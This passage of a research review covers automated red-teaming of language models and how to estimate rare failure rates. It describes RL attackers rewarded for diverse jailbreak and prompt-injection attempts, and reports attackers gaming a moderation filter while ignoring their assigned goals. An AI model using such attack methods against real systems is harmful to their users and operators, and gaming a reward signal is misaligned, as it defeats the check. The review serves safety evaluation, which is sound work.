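A simple remedy is to make the attacker's choice of words more random. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested this with a bonus for randomness at the start of each attack. The average distance between attacks on the same request rose from 0.30 to 0.34, while the success rate fell from 84 to 73 percent. A second method, which adjusts training to keep randomness steady, changed neither figure noticeably. The team read the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly varied the surface setting, while the underlying approach stayed much the same.

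Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven red-teaming instead rewards each prompt for differing from the attacker's earlier ones, much as Borgarelli and colleagues' 1/k bonus rewards actions that a fuzzer has rarely tried. The attacker receives two novelty scores and a bonus for randomness on top of the usual reward. One score measures diversity in wording and falls when a prompt shares short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other measures diversity in overall meaning and falls when the prompt's embedding is close to theirs.

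When the target's task was to continue text, curiosity-driven training produced about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with more varied prompts. Against two models that follow instructions, it produced both a larger number of toxic responses and more varied prompts. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more random, increased diversity much less than curiosity-driven training did. The weights on the novelty scores need tuning, because if they are too large, novelty counts for more than success.

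Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew responses classed as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had given none on an earlier benchmark. But the four examples in the main text look more like confused refusals than abuse. In one, the model says that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gives this a 51 percent chance of being toxic. A search for novelty can apparently find the classifier's errors as well as the chat model's.

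Later tests were less favourable. *DiveR-CT* reports that rewards based on the meaning of past prompts help at first but help less as training continues. Researchers at OpenAI also used curiosity as a baseline, and found that its attacks scored as fairly diverse but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

### Rewarding a different style

That comparison comes from Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first uses a language model to produce many goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts that differ from its previous ones:

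diversity reward = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Two attacks that use the same trick to request different things would look different in an ordinary embedding. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compare the rest, which they treat as the attack's style. They also multiply the diversity reward by the success reward, so an attack that succeeds by repeating an earlier one receives very little reward. Finally, they penalize long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise increase its diversity score by adding irrelevant text.

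They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs per version. In the table, higher diversity means that attacks are further apart.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, no reward for differing | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
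| Separate goals, reward for differing overall | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, reward for differing in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method recovered much of the variety that training for success had removed, though its success rate was moderately lower. Both the separate goals and the reward for differing contributed. But this success rate counts any answer that a general moderation filter flagged, and the attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore their goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met the assigned goals, the success rate was 15 percent without the reward for differing and 3 percent with it.

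In a separate experiment on prompt injection, where only the assigned goal counted, the reward for differing in style raised style diversity from 0.56 to 0.62 and the success rate from 32 to 35 percent. Both gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. Beutel and colleagues also report that results were sensitive to the details of the reward. Padmakumar and colleagues had a similar problem when adding a diversity reward made some of their training runs collapse.

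### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity search evolves a varied collection of good solutions, with diversity defined by categories chosen in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced a version for prompts. According to the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the method keeps prompts in a grid whose axes might be the category of harm and the style of attack. It repeatedly picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, generates a new prompt to suit that cell, and keeps the best prompt for each cell. Filling a cell is much like reaching a new edge in AFL, since it preserves a discovery that a search for the highest score would discard.

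The original method can store only one prompt per cell, and it cannot reward a kind of attack that its designers left out of the grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes the first limit by keeping several prompts in each cell. On one target, it produced 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for the original, but it is unknown how many weaknesses these prompts exposed.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine the grid with reinforcement learning. They use 14 categories of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells, and train four attackers that specialise in different styles. An attacker earns the most when its prompt draws a harmful answer and also fits the requested cell:

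reward = P(requested category) × P(requested style) × harm score

Judges estimate all three factors. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-Score is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompts in all cells. The method improved coverage by about 28 percent and the QD-Score by about 26 percent over earlier methods. Both measures use the same grid that the reward encouraged the attackers to fill, so the gains don't show that the attackers would also find more failures outside it.

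Two filled cells may also represent a single weakness. One reason the thesis gives for using the grid is that a prompt that works for one category of harm often works for another after small changes. This makes the search efficient, but it also suggests that many cells in the same column may depend on one fault in the target.

### When a new prompt is not a new weakness

One faulty line of code can make a program crash on thousands of different files, and a programmer can confirm the cause by fixing the line and running the files again. Embeddings, word overlap and grids all describe the prompts rather than the mistakes they trigger, which is like comparing the files by how they look. Two prompts with no words in common may work because the target makes the same mistake with both, while two that differ by a few words may work for different reasons.

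The nearest equivalent to repairing a bug and rerunning the crashing files is to train the target on one set of attacks and then see which other attacks still work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for prompt injection, using attacks found by two existing reinforcement learning methods that already included terms meant to encourage variety. Against one small model, the more successful method broke 69 percent of the training tasks and the other broke 33 percent. Yet after training on the more successful method's attacks, the model failed on 47.5 percent of new tasks under the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, compared with 27.5 percent after training on the other method's attacks.

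The more successful method also gave the worse defender in two of the three other comparisons. But in each of those three, the defenders' results differed by only one or two of the 40 test tasks. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a higher attack success rate does not guarantee better training data, but weak evidence that it makes the data worse.

He and colleagues also measured directly whether the attackers kept finding new strategies. A language model described how each successful attack worked, and a statistical method reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of published attacks. For one of the existing methods, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another, although the method kept finding successful attacks. The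 other method's score stalled or fell after the early stages. He and colleagues conclude that an attacker can satisfy rewards for varied wording by rephrasing a few strategies.

Their own attacker earns an extra reward when the strategies already found explain a successful attack poorly. It scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two targets. Defining diversity by strategy comes closer to the underlying weakness than defining it by wording, but it relies on language models to recognise a new strategy, and the published attacks used for scoring were all of one type.

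## Can a search for failures say how common they are?

A search can show that a failure is possible, but its hit rate does not show how often the failure occurs in use. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that drew offensive replies from a chatbot more than 40 percent of the time, but that figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks. To estimate a rate, a tester needs either independent random tests or a record of how strongly the search favoured each test it ran.

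### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs independently and at random from those that people really use, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from finding the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above about 3/n, a run of n tests would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

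A run of 100,000 tests with no failures is thus consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 failures over a billion queries. The true number could be zero, but the tester would need three billion tests with no failures to lower the upper limit to one failure in a billion.

The rule depends on where the tests come from. Random tests support conclusions about reliability if they follow the program's operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs it will receive in use (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024, *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*). The oracle that judges each result must also recognise every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

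The rule of three doesn't apply to guided tests because each result changes which tests come next. Suppose a bandit algorithm runs 100,000 tests without a failure but uses 99,000 of them on one style of prompt. Even if it chose the other 1,000 at random from all other styles, the upper bound on the failure rate for those styles would be 3 in 1,000, which is 100 times higher than the 3 in 100,000 that the rule would give for the full run. When a guided search does find failures, its hit rate usually overstates the failure rate in use because the search favors tests that are likely to fail.

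### What a fuzzer has not found

Fuzzing researchers face a similar problem when a long campaign produces no crashes. They want to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal a bug. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a solution from ecologists, who estimate from a sample of insects how many species they have missed. Each fuzzing input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes.

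The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next input belongs to a new species:

chance of a new species ≈ f₁ / n

Here *n* is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The formula works because if we removed one input at random from the record and then added it back, it would count as a discovery only if no other input belonged to its species, and this is true of f₁ of the *n* inputs.

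Böhme ran AFL on djpeg, a JPEG decoder. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been seen exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million, or one new path every 15 minutes. No input had crashed djpeg, so a crash would have counted as a new path, and the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

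If AFL's inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a much smaller upper limit on the crash rate, about 1 in 42 million. The Good-Turing estimate has the advantage of showing how fast new behaviour is still turning up, which helps a tester decide when to stop. But it also assumes that the odds stay the same from one input to the next, and a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them with every seed it adds. In Zalewski's experiment, for example, AFL became about 256 times as likely to produce both correct header bytes once it had found the first.

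Böhme's own data contain a jump of this kind. Ten minutes into the campaign, AFL had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate overall. Later, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when the search adapts.

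Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the Good-Turing estimator, as usually applied, has the opposite fault when the fuzzing is random. Testers often count places in the code instead of whole paths, and one run can reach many new places. If the first run visits 23 places, the formula gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one place no other run reached. On eight programs, this cut the median error to about a fifth.

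Even so, newly reached code usually contains no bug. On four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme's estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the real chance of hitting a bug, and the Good-Turing estimate was roughly 120 to 3,600 times that chance.

The problem is still unsettled for coverage-guided fuzzing. In Lee and Böhme's results, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their adapted version was too high, typically by a factor of about 30, partly because it assigns each untried seed a 50 percent chance of leading to something new. The two estimates for the same campaign differed on average by about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000). The low estimate is more dangerous because a tester relying on it could stop while discoveries are still likely.

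One proposed remedy is to wait until late in a campaign, when coverage feedback has little left to add. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach become reliable once the number of places seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They published the plan in February 2026, before they had results.

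### Reweighting a biased sample

Ecologists also search adaptively, for example by looking more closely wherever they have found a rare animal. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that they can correct the resulting bias with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives an observation less weight the more likely the procedure was to include it. The paper recommends developing similar corrections for search-based testing.

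Importance sampling applies the same principle to a sampler whose probabilities are known. Suppose a model gives an answer *y* with probability p(y), and an altered version of the model gives it with probability q(y). A tester can draw *N* answers from the altered version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [ p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ) ] · F(yᵢ)

where F(y) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, if the original model fails once in a million answers and the altered one fails once in 100, each failure is 10,000 times too common and therefore counts as only 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about ten failures, and the estimate would be 10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

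The estimate is correct on average if the altered model has some chance of producing every failure that the original can produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the altered model fails in the first way once in 100 answers but in the second only once in 100 million. Nearly every sample of 1,000 answers will then contain no failure of the second kind and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true rate. About one sample in 100,000 will contain such a failure, and because that failure has a weight of 100, the estimate from that sample will jump to 10 percent.

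Yang and colleagues express the problem in a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = (μ² / N) · [ (1 − r) / r + D / r ]

Here μ is the true failure rate and *r* is the altered model's failure rate. *D* measures how unevenly the altered model raises the rates of the different ways of failing, and is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. In the example, the altered model fails 5,000 times as often as the original, but its estimates have about 50 times the variance of those from plain random sampling.

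Rewarding an attacker only for success raises *r* but does nothing to keep *D* small. Tava's experiments showed that an attacker trained this way can come to rely on a few approaches, so it would be a poor sampler for estimating rates even if its probabilities were known.

Most red-teaming searches could not use the formula anyway, because nobody can calculate how likely an ordinary user is to type a given prompt, even if the tester can calculate how likely the attacker model was to write it. The studies below that use reweighting therefore keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's answer is a failure.

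### How often one prompt fails

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first put 313 harmful requests to five open models. They recorded each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one answer the judge marked as harmful.

| Model | Most likely answer only | 10,000 sampled answers |
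|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake, since 10,000 answers give it many chances to flag a harmless one. But the table shows that a single answer tells us little about a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten percentage points in the second.

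Angell and colleagues then applied importance sampling, using a version of each model that they had altered to give harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would most likely contain no failures.

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported estimates for much rarer events. Wu and Hilton had earlier used importance sampling to estimate how often random inputs would make a particular word the model's top choice. Yang and colleagues, like Angell and colleagues, instead studied the random variation in a model's answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues need examples of the unwanted behaviour to build their altered model, and these are hard to obtain for very rare failures. Yang and colleagues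 guide the alteration with a substitute score that is available before any failure has occurred, much as coverage guides a fuzzer before its first crash. They also penalise the altered model for moving too far from the original, to keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven.

Such estimates are hard to check. Measuring the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10 percent by plain sampling would take around 100 billion answers. Yang and colleagues therefore mostly chose events whose probabilities they could calculate another way, such as a certain word appearing in a short passage. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so every passage provides information about how likely the chosen word is, even if the word never appears.

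They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single words that GPT-2 produces with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, their method, including training the altered model, needed less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling would have needed for the same accuracy. After training, with 128 passages per estimate, 95 percent of estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value, on average across GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million.

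For more common events, the training uses more computing than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in a given order, which had a probability of about 1 in 400, the method used roughly 60 times as much computing as plain sampling. It began to save computing when the probability fell to around 1 in 30,000. The savings were also smaller when the three words could appear in any order, because the altered model then had to cover more ways of producing the event.

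None of these events is a realistic safety failure, and the substitute scores were unusually good because Yang and colleagues knew exactly which words to look for. They also warn that the weights in a sample can look steady even when the altered model's samples leave out an important kind of failure. Their results show that probabilities of one in a billion can be measured in principle, but they don't yet show that anyone can measure a large model's chance of giving dangerous advice when that chance is so small.

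In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model, not an altered one. Their method periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models. Feedback can therefore guide a search without distorting the estimate, as long as the method accounts for that shift.

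### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A deployed model receives many prompts, and some are far more likely than others to draw a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how the risk grows with the number of prompts. They based their forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour being studied. Testing a prompt once gives only a pass or a fail, so two prompts that both pass can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 100 and one in a billion.

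Jones and colleagues focus on the prompts with the largest values, because these often account for most of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that for large *n*

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

with constants *C* and *k* that depend on the model and the behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred prompts, fit the two constants to the ten largest, and use the curve to predict values for many more prompts.

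Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

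To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used random sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

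The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the values rather than only the ten largest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

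The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to nearly 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they could not test this. The method also requires the measured prompts to come from the same source as the prompts the model receives in deployment. A guided search would find larger elicitation probabilities, but the tester would not know how many ordinary prompts each one represented, and so would have no value of *n* to put into the formula.

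### Ordinary users and determined attackers

To estimate how many users will run into a failure, a developer needs its rate, measured with random tests drawn from real use or with correctly weighted tests. Even if that rate is low, a developer worried about attackers needs to know the worst failure someone could find by trying.

Two models could each fail on one in a million ordinary queries, but in different ways. Each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of making the first fail. The second always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other. Ordinary users would see failures equally often from both. An attacker would need about a million tries for each failure of the first model, but anyone who found a prompt that makes the second model fail could use it to make the model fail every time.

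Zalewski's software example is more extreme. Random testing would practically never find a bug behind its 14-character password, but someone who can read the password in the code needs only one attempt.

An attacker can also reword a request. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no hostile purpose could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording therefore doesn't guarantee a low probability for another.

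A guided search is better suited to this question, but it can only set a lower bound on the worst case. If it finds a prompt that fails half the time, the worst-case failure rate is at least half. A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound equivalent to 3/n, because a stronger attacker might still succeed. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can miss a behaviour by searching in the wrong place or settling on a local optimum. They add that it can also find failures too rare to come up in practice, which would matter to someone defending against attackers but not to someone estimating how many users will be affected.

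Residual risk in fuzzing doesn't exactly fit either question. Böhme points out that the estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations. It therefore gives some idea of how well an attacker would do with the same fuzzer and seeds, but not how well one would do by starting from different files or reading the source code.

Finding a failure can also change how common it is. If an attacker publishes a prompt that works and thousands of people copy it, the prompt becomes part of ordinary use, and the developer has to measure the rate again. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, or users who find new uses for it.
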